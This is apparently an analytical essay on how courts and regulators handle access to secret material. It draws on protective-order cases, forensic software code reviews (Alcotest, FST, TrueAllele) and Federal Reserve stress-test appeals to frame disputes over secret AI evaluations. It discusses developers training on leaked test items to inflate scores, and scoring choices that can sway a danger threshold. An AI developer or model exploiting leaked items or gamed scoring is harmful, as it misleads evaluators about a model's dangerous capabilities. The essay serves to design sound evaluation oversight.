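American courts decide which lawyers may read a competitor's secrets largely by asking whether they take part in "competitive decision-making". The phrase comes from *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984). The trade court had denied a steel company's in-house lawyers access to confidential information because they worked in-house, and the Federal Circuit held that this was not a sufficient reason. In-house lawyers have the same professional duties as outside ones, and some outside lawyers are close enough to a client to sit on its board. A court should look at what each lawyer does. The risk comes from those who advise on or take part in decisions, such as those about prices or product design, for which information about a competitor would be useful.

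Courts used the test to exclude a lawyer in *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp.* (1992). Brown Bag had sued Symantec for copying its software, and a magistrate judge barred Brown Bag's in-house lawyer from reading Symantec's trade secrets but let an independent consultant examine them. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit approved the arrangement. The lawyer advised Brown Bag on contracts, marketing and employment, so after reading the secrets he would have had to either stop giving such advice or risk revealing what he knew.

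Neither court assumed that the lawyers were dishonest. A lawyer who has read a rival's costs cannot unlearn them, and may advise a client differently without meaning to. Courts also apply this reasoning to technical work. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the Federal Circuit accepted that a protective order may temporarily bar lawyers who have read an opponent's technical secrets from working on patent applications in the same field, provided that the bar's scope and length fit the risk.

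For an AI test, the equivalent question is whether someone influences how a model is trained. A developer's employment lawyer might get access, while an engineer who chooses training data would not. An outside expert could also be refused if they advise another AI company on training. Someone who reads 500 test items won't remember them word for word, but may easily remember that half of them concern the same kind of software flaw. A developer could use that fact to direct its training, even without learning any of the questions.

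### How often people break the orders

The Commission publishes an annual summary of its breach investigations. It described nine cases in its fiscal 2023 summary and four in its fiscal 2024 summary, and found a breach in all thirteen. The table shows counts of what happened in them.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with a breach | 9 | 4 |
| Confidential information in a public filing | 6 | 3 |
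| Other causes | 3 | 1 |
| Cases in which a firm sent the information to its own client | 2 | 2 |
| Private reprimands | 15 | 6 |
| Warning letters | 9 | 2 |
| Public reprimands or bans | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are small for an agency that completed 165 investigations in fiscal 2025, although some of those were economic studies unlikely to need a protective order. The counts also omit undetected breaches and those that administrative law judges handle themselves in section 337 cases.

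Most of the thirteen cases were clerical mistakes. Lawyers filed the wrong version of a document, forgot to mark it confidential, or covered text that could still be recovered electronically. One economic consultant showed a slide containing confidential prices at two meetings and then displayed it on a large screen at a public hearing. The Commission classed twelve of the cases as entirely inadvertent. In the other, lawyers deliberately used confidential material in a related lawsuit before they had finalised an agreement allowing it, and then filed a confidential exhibit publicly by accident.

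One firm failed to destroy all the confidential material it held. A lawyer who had not signed the protective order found a confidential document left over from a finished case, used it as a template in an unrelated case and revealed some of its contents to the lawyers in that case. The firm then assured the Commission that it had destroyed everything, but about five years later it found more of the material in a misnamed archive folder.

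For an AI evaluator, the most worrying cases are the four in which a firm sent confidential information to its own client. The clients had not asked for it, and the firms generally asked them to destroy it. But a test item sent to a developer this way would have reached the one organisation the order was meant to keep it from.

In nine of the thirteen cases, someone outside the responsible firm spotted the problem, usually an opposing lawyer who saw the document in a public file. A leak of test items to a developer could happen in private, where outsiders might not notice it. The low number of reported breaches therefore suggests that professionals rarely misfile documents, but it is weaker evidence that clients rarely learn secrets.

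The Commission gave weight to prompt reporting, new precautions and a clean recent record, and never imposed more than a private reprimand. It withholds the names of people under investigation unless it issues a public sanction or finds that disclosure is necessary. Leniency encourages people to report their own mistakes, which is valuable when those mistakes would otherwise go undiscovered. But it may not reassure an outside organisation deciding whether to lend its dataset to a government test.

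### The Apple v. Samsung leak

A well-known leak of attorneys'-eyes-only evidence came to light in 2013, in Apple's patent lawsuit against Samsung in California. Apple had handed over its patent licences with Nokia and several other companies. The protective order let Samsung's outside lawyers and experts read the terms, but not Samsung itself.

An expert for Samsung discussed the licences in a draft damages report. In March 2012, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, prepared a copy for its client but failed to black out all the confidential terms. The firm put the report on a file-sharing site that Samsung employees could use and emailed them instructions for opening it. The information reached more than fifty Samsung employees, including senior licensing executives.

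Apple and Nokia learned of it more than a year later. In June 2013, Samsung and Nokia were negotiating their own licence. According to a sworn statement by a Nokia executive, his Samsung counterpart said he knew the terms of Nokia's deal with Apple and recited some of them. Apple and Nokia asked the court for sanctions. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Samsung to produce emails and make witnesses available, and he inspected many of the documents privately.

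In January 2014, he ruled that Quinn Emanuel had broken the order and told it to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs from the leak, which came to more than $2 million. He imposed no harsher penalty because he did not find enough evidence that the firm or Samsung had deliberately misused the information.

A redaction mistake still happened even though the law firm was experienced, the order was strict and the client was a party to the case, so the court could have punished either the firm or the client. The leak was discovered because someone apparently mentioned the secret to a person who recognised it, but an engineer who found test items in a shared folder would have no reason to mention them to the evaluator.

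An expert who reads test items only on the evaluator's computers has no file to send to the wrong person. Someone who knows the items should still check the expert's report before it goes to the developer, because a junior lawyer may not realise that a seemingly innocuous sentence gives away an answer.

### A leaked price and a leaked test item

Leaked prices can damage a company because a rival that knows its bid can undercut it. Nokia had good reason to keep Samsung from learning what Apple had paid. But prices go out of date as costs change and contracts expire. A court can often estimate the loss in money, and a company that learns of the leak can change its next offer.

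A leaked test item may cause trouble for longer, because once a developer has trained a model on it, deleting the document does not remove the item's effect on that model or on another model trained on that model's answers. The evaluator may have to replace the item and retest older models to keep comparisons fair, and it may not know which items to replace.

If the item describes a working attack on a computer network, attackers can also use it until the owners of vulnerable systems fix the weakness.

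Disclosure does less harm when the information is easy to replace. A secret manufacturing process can stay valuable for decades, while a multiple-choice question on general knowledge may be easy to replace. An evaluator with a large reserve of equivalent questions can retire the disputed ones before an expert sees them, but one with only forty carefully built hacking tasks would lose much more if they leaked. It therefore has a stronger case for requiring the expert to examine them in its own building.

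## Breathalyser and DNA software: what defence experts found in secret source code

American criminal courts often rely on software whose source code, the instructions that programmers write, is a trade secret. In a few cases, judges have let experts read the code under a protective order, much as an expert might read a secret AI test. The experts found faults that earlier testing had missed. But they missed things too, and the vendors have a serious argument that testing a program reveals more than reading its code.

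### The Alcotest breathalyser

In *State v. Chun* (2008), twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to decide whether prosecutors could rely on it. In New Jersey, driving with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more is an offence in itself, so the machine's printout could be enough to convict someone.

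The court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the technical evidence. He proposed a standard protective order for the source code, but Draeger refused to disclose the code on any terms and declined to join the case. King held four months of hearings without the code and relied on black-box testing, which checks whether a machine correctly measures samples of known alcohol concentration without examining how it works. In February 2007, he found the Alcotest generally reliable.

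Draeger then changed its mind and joined the case. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a review of the code because the defendants' constitutional rights were at stake, though it saw "considerable force" in the argument that how a machine works matters little if it measures known samples correctly. The court wanted a single independent software firm to do the review, to protect Draeger's secrets. The two sides could not agree on a firm and King did not feel equipped to choose one, so each side hired its own at its own expense. The firms disagreed, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

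The table shows the main disputes about the software.

| Feature | How it came to light | Effect | The court's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | Draeger's expert found it in the code | Could report too high a result after three breath samples | Recalculate results and correct the code |
| Disabled detection of catastrophic errors | Code review | Machine would probably freeze; no evidence of false results | Switch detection back on |
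| Extra weight for later measurements | Code review | Emphasised air from deep in the lungs | Accepted |
| Correction for an ageing fuel cell | Draeger's programmer disclosed it in testimony | Slightly raised some readings | Accepted, but with recalibration every six months |
| Doubled tolerance | Known before the code review | Accepted samples that disagreed too much | Exclude results outside a narrower range |

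The buffer overflow was the only fault from the code review that the court thought could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest measures each breath sample with both infrared light and a fuel cell, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. Two samples give four readings. If these disagree too much, the machine takes a third sample, which brings the total to six, but the programmer had left room for only four in one part of the calculation. The overflow corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

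Data from an earlier pilot suggested that up to 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third sample. If each of the six readings were equally likely to be the lowest, the fault would affect fewer than one test in a hundred. Black-box testing could easily miss it, because a machine correctly measuring a known solution should rarely need a third sample.

The doubled tolerance probably affected more people. New Jersey's version of the software allowed two samples to differ by twice as much as the court thought proper, so the machine almost never required a third. The court required every reading to be within 5% or 0.005 percentage points of the average, whichever range was wider. In one of its examples, the four readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so the acceptable range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 reading makes the whole report inadmissible.

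The defence's expert alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court considered most of his criticisms stylistic or theoretical. Neither firm noticed the fuel-cell correction until Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, mentioned it near the end of his testimony. Still, Draeger's expert found the buffer overflow because the defendants had insisted on a review. An AI evaluator might similarly find its own mistakes while preparing for an outside expert's visit.

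The court let drunk-driving prosecutions resume but ordered the state to check the results in pending cases using worksheets attached to the order. It also told the state to have the software locked so that only Draeger could change it, to print the software version on every report, and to give specific public notice of future changes. In 2013, defendants complained that the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court again found the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

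### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

In *United States v. Johnson*, the secret program was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's crime laboratory used to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability if an unrelated person had contributed instead. A ratio well above one is evidence that the suspect contributed.

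Police found two guns in the apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to give the defence FST's source code, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). Her protective order barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code.

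Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed the code for Johnson and concluded in an affidavit that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned". One reason was an undisclosed step that dropped data. A DNA profile covers several places in the genome, called loci, where people carry different variants. FST left a locus out of the calculation if the frequencies of the variants there added up to more than 0.97. A New Jersey appeals court recounted in *State v. Pickett* (2021) that the program did not alert the user to this, and that reviewers found no mention of the step in FST's publications or validation materials.

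Such a locus usually gives little information about who contributed the DNA, because the variants are so common, but dropping it can still change the result. Suppose three loci contribute factors of 10, 8 and 0.5, which multiply to a ratio of 40. Dropping the last factor, which favours the suspect, doubles the ratio to 80. Dropping a factor above one would lower the ratio.

The step may not have been in the program the laboratory originally validated. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, disclosed in 2017 that his team had found a mathematical problem soon after starting casework with FST in 2011. They took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. Before using it again, they ran a "performance check" but did not repeat the full validation or tell the state's oversight commission. Defence lawyers suspected this rewrite had added the step that dropped data.

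An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by validating a test, fixing a bug in the scoring program and then citing the old validation to support new scores. A developer could detect this from a dated list of changes without seeing any test items.

### How the FST code became public

The laboratory estimated that it had used FST in about 1,350 cases. Caproni's order prevented Johnson's lawyers and experts from telling defendants in the other cases what they had learned. In September 2017, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, asked her to lift the order because of the public interest in the code. The laboratory did not oppose the request, having replaced FST with a newer program at the start of that year. Caproni lifted the order in October, and ProPublica published the code.

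An AI evaluator would worry about its test items being published. FST was out of use by the time its code became public, and a court could similarly wait to release an evaluator's items until they had been retired, and keep any hazardous ones secret.

Secrecy can also harm other developers. If one company's expert finds that a scoring program marks correct answers wrong, every model that took the test may have the wrong score. The protective order could require the evaluator to correct all the affected scores and announce the type of error. In *Chun*, the New Jersey court ordered corrections in all pending cases, including those of drivers who had not hired an expert.

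It is less clear how much the dropped data distorted FST's results. The laboratory called Adams's criticisms cosmetic, and a state scientific subcommittee found no merit in a complaint about its methods. A New York state judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded FST evidence in two cases in 2014 and two more in 2017, but in *United States v. Jones* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to admit it. Adams had shown that the program did something its documentation did not mention, which is easier to prove than a serious error in a particular result.

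### TrueAllele and the terms of access

In *Pickett*, the parties disputed whether the defence could have meaningful access at all. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route where they had chased Corey Pickett. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for traditional analysis. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source.

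At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts admitted novel scientific evidence only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified about TrueAllele for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and its development records. Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten competing groups. He also said the defence did not need it, because more than thirty validation studies and publications were available.

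Cybergenetics nevertheless offered an inspection on these terms:

- Only the defence's expert could see the code, at a time and place the company chose, with a company representative watching and a camera recording.
- The expert could not bring a phone or tablet, and could take only handwritten notes, which the company would keep.
- The expert could not have any commercial, research or employment interest in competing software.
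- The expert would owe an automatic $1 million for a breach.

The company later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, and the state offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office. But the rule on handwriting and the $1 million liability remained, and the state also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

Adams, now Pickett's expert, said that a rigorous inspection would require him to run the program as well as read it. He would also need to consult biologists and statisticians, which a ban on email would make difficult. He doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability. The defence proposed that he work on a separate computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with suitable software and permission to copy relevant excerpts into his report. It accepted a ban on experts with a commercial interest in competing programs, and proposed civil and criminal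 sanctions for deliberate breaches.

The trial judge refused to order disclosure, and the appeals court reversed him. It held that a defendant must show a particularised need for the code, and told judges to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how a protective order or other safeguard could protect the company's intellectual property;
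4. any other relevant facts particular to the case.

Pickett met this standard. Adams had explained in detail what he needed and why, and other courts had used protective orders for similar code. The court left the exact terms to the trial judge but was unimpressed by those the company proposed. It knew of no source-code disclosure order that imposed automatic damages. Perlin himself had estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court took this as proof that looking at the code and taking notes by hand would not be enough.

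A developer contesting an AI test could use the four factors to frame its request. It would be wise to ask for the scoring program, its list of changes and the logs of particular runs, and to include an expert's statement on what each might reveal. But the court relied on a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial, so a company contesting a regulator's finding would have to rely on due process, as the importer did in *Royal Brush*, or on a statute.

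The ruling is also unusual. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings it examined in which parties had contested access to TrueAllele's code. It also describes a problem in such disputes, which is that a party must show why it needs the secret material but may need the material to do so. Pickett partly avoided this problem by pointing to faults that reviewers had found in other programs. The first developer to challenge a particular AI test may likewise be able to point to errors in similar tests.

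### Whether testing is enough

The prosecutor's office asked the court to reconsider. In the *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, assistant prosecutor Stephanie Davis Elson argued that scientists establish whether software works by testing it. She wrote that people check Microsoft Word by typing and seeing whether the right words appear, without needing to read its code. A commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics had taken a similar view in 2016. It did not consider reading source code useful for finding facts in court, and thought a rigorous validation study should reveal coding errors.

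Elson also cited a 2020 article by developers of STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, who knew of no documented case of someone discovering a coding error by reading code. In their experience, a test first reveals odd behaviour, and programmers then find the cause in the code. They said reviewers had also found FST's dropped data this way, and they called the data-dropping step minor and largely innocuous.

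These objections expose some weak points in the *Pickett* opinion. The court said that discoveries in the code had forced New York to abandon FST, but the laboratory denied this and said it had changed programs to keep up with FBI standards. The court also cited errors in STRmix as a reason to read code, though it acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion that testing had detected them first. In a separate statement, STRmix's developers complained that some of the briefs supporting Pickett had misdescribed their program (STRmix, 2021).

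But in *Chun*, reading the code did reveal an error. The New Jersey Supreme Court stated that the source code analysis had identified the buffer overflow, which four months of hearings based on black-box testing had failed to reveal. Tests cover only the situations that testers think to include, and reading the code can show them which unusual ones to try.

Testing is also less conclusive for a DNA program than for a breathalyser. A technician can check a breathalyser against a solution with a known alcohol concentration, but a likelihood ratio has no independently known true value. Tests on known mixtures can show that a program usually gives high ratios to people who contributed DNA and low ratios to those who didn't, but not whether a ratio of 66 million should have been 6 million.

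The *Pickett* court had further reasons to doubt TrueAllele's validation studies. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had co-written six of those. Elson replied that Perlin had co-authors, and that publication lets independent scientists criticise the work. This fairly answers the charge of bias, but critics who have only the published method cannot check whether the code follows it. Upturn, an organisation that studies technology and justice, added that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies.

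An expert should ideally be able to both read the code and run the software. Even by the STRmix developers' account, someone has to look at the code to find out why a test went wrong. Adams asked to run TrueAllele so that an expert who found a suspicious line in the code could check whether it changed the result.

### What corresponds to source code in an AI test

A scoring script, the program that turns a model's answers into a score, is the closest equivalent to forensic source code. But an expert reviewing an AI test would usually need other material too.

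| Forensic material | Equivalent in an AI test | What an expert might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Scoring script | Dropped items, or correct answers marked wrong |
| Known samples used for checking | Answers that people have already graded | Types of answer that the script grades badly |
| Machine settings and software version | Prompts, tools, time limits and model version | A model that ran out of time, or the wrong model |
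| Individual readings | Run logs and the result for each item | A total that does not match the recorded results |
| List of software changes | List of changes to items and scripts | A change made after the last validation |

The questions in an AI test have no exact counterpart in breath or DNA testing. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can make the score misleading even if the scoring script is perfect. An expert who receives only the script could find a fault like FST's dropped data but could not judge the questions.

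Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 45, fails 40 and crashes on the other 15. The model scores 45% if the scoring script counts the crashes as failures, but 53% (45 out of 85) if the script leaves them out without reporting it. An agency that treats any score above 50% as dangerous would judge the model dangerous under the second method but not the first. The developer could discover this from the script and a list of numbered results, without seeing the tasks.

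An evaluator could therefore often give the developer the scoring script directly, after removing answer keys and anything else that reveals the test items. It could reserve the items and full run logs for an expert working under a protective order. The expert would need the logs to spot undeserved credit of the kind CAISI found in its own transcripts.

Reading the script is less informative when another AI model grades the answers. The script may contain little more than an instruction to compare an answer with a reference solution, and nobody can predict how the grading model will treat a particular answer by inspecting its billions of internal numbers. The expert would also need the grading instructions and the exact version of the grading model. The most useful check would probably be for people to regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the original grades, with the sample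 including both answers graded as successes and answers graded as failures.

Cen and colleagues argue that courts can often substitute one kind of access for another. Someone who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn much the same from its logs and from permission to query it, given enough computing power. Their cases mostly involve people challenging an AI system, but in a dispute over a secret test, the AI company seeks access. It already has the model, computers and engineers but lacks the test items and the evaluator's records, so letting it rerun its own model on public questions would add little.

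The inspection terms matter as much as the list of materials. *Pickett* suggests letting the expert run the scoring script on a secure computer, type notes and consult a statistician who has accepted the same order. The evaluator could check the notes for test content before the expert takes them out of the room. An AI evaluator has a better reason than Cybergenetics to forbid copying, because a developer could train on copied test items. But that does not justify making the expert write everything by hand.

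The evaluator also has to keep the evidence. New Jersey could use a worksheet to correct for the Alcotest's buffer overflow because each printout listed every reading. If an AI evaluator saves only the final percentage, even an expert who finds an error in the scoring script cannot work out the correct score. The evaluator would have to run the test again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

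## The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests: appeals against a secret model

Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in a severe recession. A bank with larger projected losses must hold more capital. The Fed long kept its full models secret, but since 2020 it has let banks ask it to reconsider their results. The Fed's staff reviewed the result, and unlike the defendants in *Chun* and *Pickett*, a bank could not send its own expert to read the secret material. From 2020 to 2025, the Fed announced decisions on ten requests and partly granted two. In September 2026 it adopted rules that open its scenarios and major model changes to public comment.

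### How the test sets a capital requirement

Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses first. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The test works as follows:

1. The Fed writes a scenario for an imaginary recession, with figures for variables such as unemployment and house prices. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cost them most.
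2. Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans and other holdings.
3. The Fed runs the data and the scenario through its models, which project the bank's income, expenses and losses over nine quarters.
4. The Fed takes the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio and adds four quarters of planned dividends. The total is the bank's stress capital buffer, which cannot be lower than 2.5%.

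If a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 9.6% in the stress test, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.4% + 0.6% = 4%. Every bank must hold a minimum of 4.5% plus its buffer, and the largest banks add a surcharge of at least 1%. A bank whose capital ratio drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on payments to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses (Federal Reserve, 2024).

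The Fed applies the same models to every bank, so identical loans get the same projected losses at any bank. This makes results comparable, but a model built on data from the whole industry may fit an unusual bank poorly. The banks knew the scenarios, their own data and the formula for the buffer, and they had a published description of the models but not the complete models.

### Why the Fed kept the models secret

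Michael Barr, a Fed governor who led its bank supervision until February 2025, defended the secrecy when his colleagues proposed to end it. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that banks would shift into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. For example, a bank might expect two kinds of loan to lose 8% in a recession, while the Fed's model projects 8% for one and 5% for the other. By moving money into the second kind, the bank could lower its capital requirement without becoming safer. If many banks did this, they would all enter a recession holding the same loans, whose losses the model had underestimated.

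Barr also expected banks to make their balance sheets look safer for the test, or to buy temporary hedges that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He feared a "model monoculture", in which banks manage themselves by the Fed's models and invest less in their own ways of finding risk.

These were predictions, and Barr did not estimate how much banks would gain from gaming the test. He complained that the Fed had not estimated this gain either, although it acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase.

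### How a bank contests its result

*Response to request for reconsideration* (Federal Reserve, 2024), a letter to Goldman Sachs, describes the procedure. The Fed tells each bank its preliminary capital buffer by 30 June. The bank has 15 days to request reconsideration and must explain its reasons in detail. Fed experts who do not work on the stress-test models examine the request, and the Fed's governing Board generally decides within 30 days. The buffer normally takes effect on 1 October, so the bank gets an answer before it has to comply.

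The reviewers look for errors in the result and check that each model worked as intended, within the Fed's published policies. It is hard for a bank to win an appeal by arguing that a model is badly designed, because a badly designed model can still work as intended.

A bank can also ask for an informal hearing, but the Board need not grant one. It refused hearings to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley because staff had already met them and no important facts remained in dispute, though a bank that cannot see the model may not know which facts to dispute.

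Morgan Stanley's request shows how much a bank had to guess. The bank suspected that the Fed had used the wrong measure of income in a tax calculation, and the Fed replied that it had used taxable income, as it had publicly described. The bank also suspected that the Fed had wrongly included private-equity holdings in one calculation of trading losses. The Fed replied that it had reviewed the model's treatment of those holdings and found no error, but it did not say in the published letter whether it had included them.

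### What Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won

In June 2024, the Fed gave Goldman Sachs a preliminary buffer of 6.4%, which brought its total requirement to 13.9%. Goldman objected that:

- the Fed had treated one-off costs from selling its lending business GreenSky as a guide to future expenses;
- it had done the same with write-downs on some of Goldman's investments;
- its revenue projections reacted too strongly to the bank's recent performance;
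- it should not use a bank's total assets to project its expenses.

The Board accepted the first two objections and lowered the buffer to 6.2%. It found that the models had worked as intended but that staff should have adjusted the data before entering it. Goldman could identify this mistake because the data was its own. An AI developer is in a similar position when it shows that an evaluator ran its model with the wrong settings.

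Goldman's complaint about revenue failed, but it led the Board to disclose slightly more. The bank said it could not see how its losses developed over the nine quarters, so the Board told staff to give every bank its projected capital path in future. Goldman Sachs (2024) welcomed the lower buffer and said it would keep pressing for a more transparent process.

Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction in its stress capital buffer in 2025, from 5.1% to 4.3%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley's preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025), the bank made ten arguments in July and four more in September. The Board accepted two of its complaints.

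One objection concerned loans that Morgan Stanley carries at market value. The bank calculated that the Fed's projected losses implied a market movement almost ten times larger than any in the historical data. The Board agreed that the model did not suit the bank's unusual mix of loans. It lowered its assumptions about how much the bank would lose on defaulted loans and how much borrowers would draw from their credit lines.

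The other concerned the bank's largest counterparty. The Fed assumes that a bank recovers 10% of what a failed counterparty owes, and Morgan Stanley argued that this was too low for this counterparty. The Board kept the 10% assumption but decided that the counterparty should not have been in the test, because it resembled the governments and international institutions that the Fed already exempts. The Board used the bank's second-largest counterparty instead.

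Morgan Stanley had noticed a real problem but proposed a different correction from the one the Board adopted. An AI developer who sees only a score may also misidentify the cause of a surprising result. An evaluator should therefore investigate the result itself as well as the developer's theory about it.

The changes to the loan assumptions seem to conflict with the Fed's policy of not adjusting projections for individual banks. If another bank held similar loans, its result may have been wrong too. But the Fed removed the counterparty's name, the bank's loss estimates and its entire tenth argument from the published letter, so other banks could not easily tell whether they had the same problem. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it would consider related improvements to the models in its next proposal.

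### The requests that failed

The Fed had refused every earlier request. It turned down five in the first year (Federal Reserve, 2020) and three more after that (Federal Reserve, 2021, 2022). No bank made a request in 2023, according to Reg Report's *No change in large bank capital requirements, Fed announces* (2023).

| Year | Banks that asked | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | BMO, Capital One, Citizens, Goldman Sachs, Regions | All refused |
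| 2021 | HSBC | Refused |
| 2022 | Bank of America, Huntington | Both refused |
| 2023 | None | No decisions |
| 2024 | Goldman Sachs | Buffer cut from 6.4% to 6.2% |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Buffer cut from 5.1% to 4.3% |

Bank of America's request, for example, attacked the Fed's method, arguing that its models relied too simply on total assets to project expenses and losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits. In the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Bank of America Corporation's stress capital buffer requirement* (2022), the Board replied that it had disclosed this approach and that the models had worked as intended. It left the buffer at 3.4% but told staff to explore improvements. Goldman made much the same argument about expenses in 2024, and Morgan Stanley made it about operational losses in 2025, but both arguments failed.

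The objection may have been wrong, since the Fed had reasons for using total assets, including patterns in past losses and the stability of the results. But the banks could not test those reasons against the full model, and the reviewers were considering a narrower question.

The internal review also appears to have missed an error. On 10 August 2020, the Fed confirmed Goldman's result after the independent group had checked the calculations. On 4 September, it corrected the figures for Goldman and Morgan Stanley after finding a mistake of its own. Goldman's total requirement fell from 13.7% to 13.6%. Morgan Stanley's fell from 13.4% to 13.2%, although the bank had not asked for a review. BNN Bloomberg's *Goldman, Morgan Stanley Face Stiffest Fed Capital Standards* gives the earlier figures.

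### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on changes to make the tests more transparent and the results less volatile. Banking groups, including the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League, still sued it before the end of the month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust requirements. They wanted the Fed to let the public comment on the models and scenarios, as agencies generally must when they make rules.

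In October 2025, the Board voted 6–1 to propose most of what the groups wanted. It published documentation of its models for comment, including the equations, the assumptions and the reasons for them, along with the scenarios for the 2026 test. Michelle Bowman, the governor now in charge of supervision, supported the change but regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

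The Fed then kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected the comments. It still ran the 2026 test. The banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that it will invite comment on the scenarios and on significant model changes every year, and will average each bank's results over two years. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that averaging will begin in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. The Fed also asked for comment on a better model of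 banks' non-interest income that would reflect differences between their businesses. A year earlier, it had rejected Morgan Stanley's complaint that the Fed projected wealth-management income from the more volatile record of investment banking.

The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules. It is unclear whether their lawsuit is still open. The Fed conceded their main demand through its own rulemaking, so an AI developer can cite the episode as a useful example but not as legal precedent.

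### The argument over disclosure

The banking groups said that transparency and public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Bowman argued that the public could also be more confident that requirements matched banks' risks. The appeals partly support the claim about accuracy, because outsiders with limited information found several problems that Fed staff had not corrected. They would probably find more if they could read the models.

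But the appeals also illustrate what Barr called a "one-way ratchet". A bank asks for reconsideration when the Fed has overestimated its losses, but has no reason to report an underestimate. Barr expected public comments to have the same bias and to push capital requirements down over time. Academics and public-interest groups can comment too, but they have less money at stake and know less about banks' portfolios.

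Barr also objected to the new models that the Fed proposed alongside disclosure. He calculated that three of them would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test, which would have lowered their capital requirements. The Fed said changes to its income and expense model would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because that model would rely partly on banks' own estimates. His criticism is of these particular models, and the Fed could have published stricter ones.

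Barr's prediction that public comment would slow the Fed down soon gained some support when the Fed froze the buffers. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, writing that the stagnation he had warned of was "occurring today". The freeze probably did not weaken the banks in 2026, since the small losses in that year's test suggest that new buffers would have been lower overall. But the losses may have been small partly because of the 2026 scenario, which Barr had described, when it was proposed, as mild by past standards.

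Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements. He thinks supervisors should use it flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. An AI agency could likewise treat a secret test result as a reason to investigate a model and base any formal order on evidence the developer can see. That would avoid much of the dispute over access, but the agency might find it hard to act when the secret result is its best evidence of danger.

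### Publishing the method and withholding the questions

Banks and AI developers can both improve a test result without improving what the test is supposed to measure. But the Fed was protecting a method, while an AI evaluator mainly needs to protect its questions. The Fed can publish a loss model and still run it next year on new data and a different recession, but an evaluator cannot reuse a leaked question in the same way.

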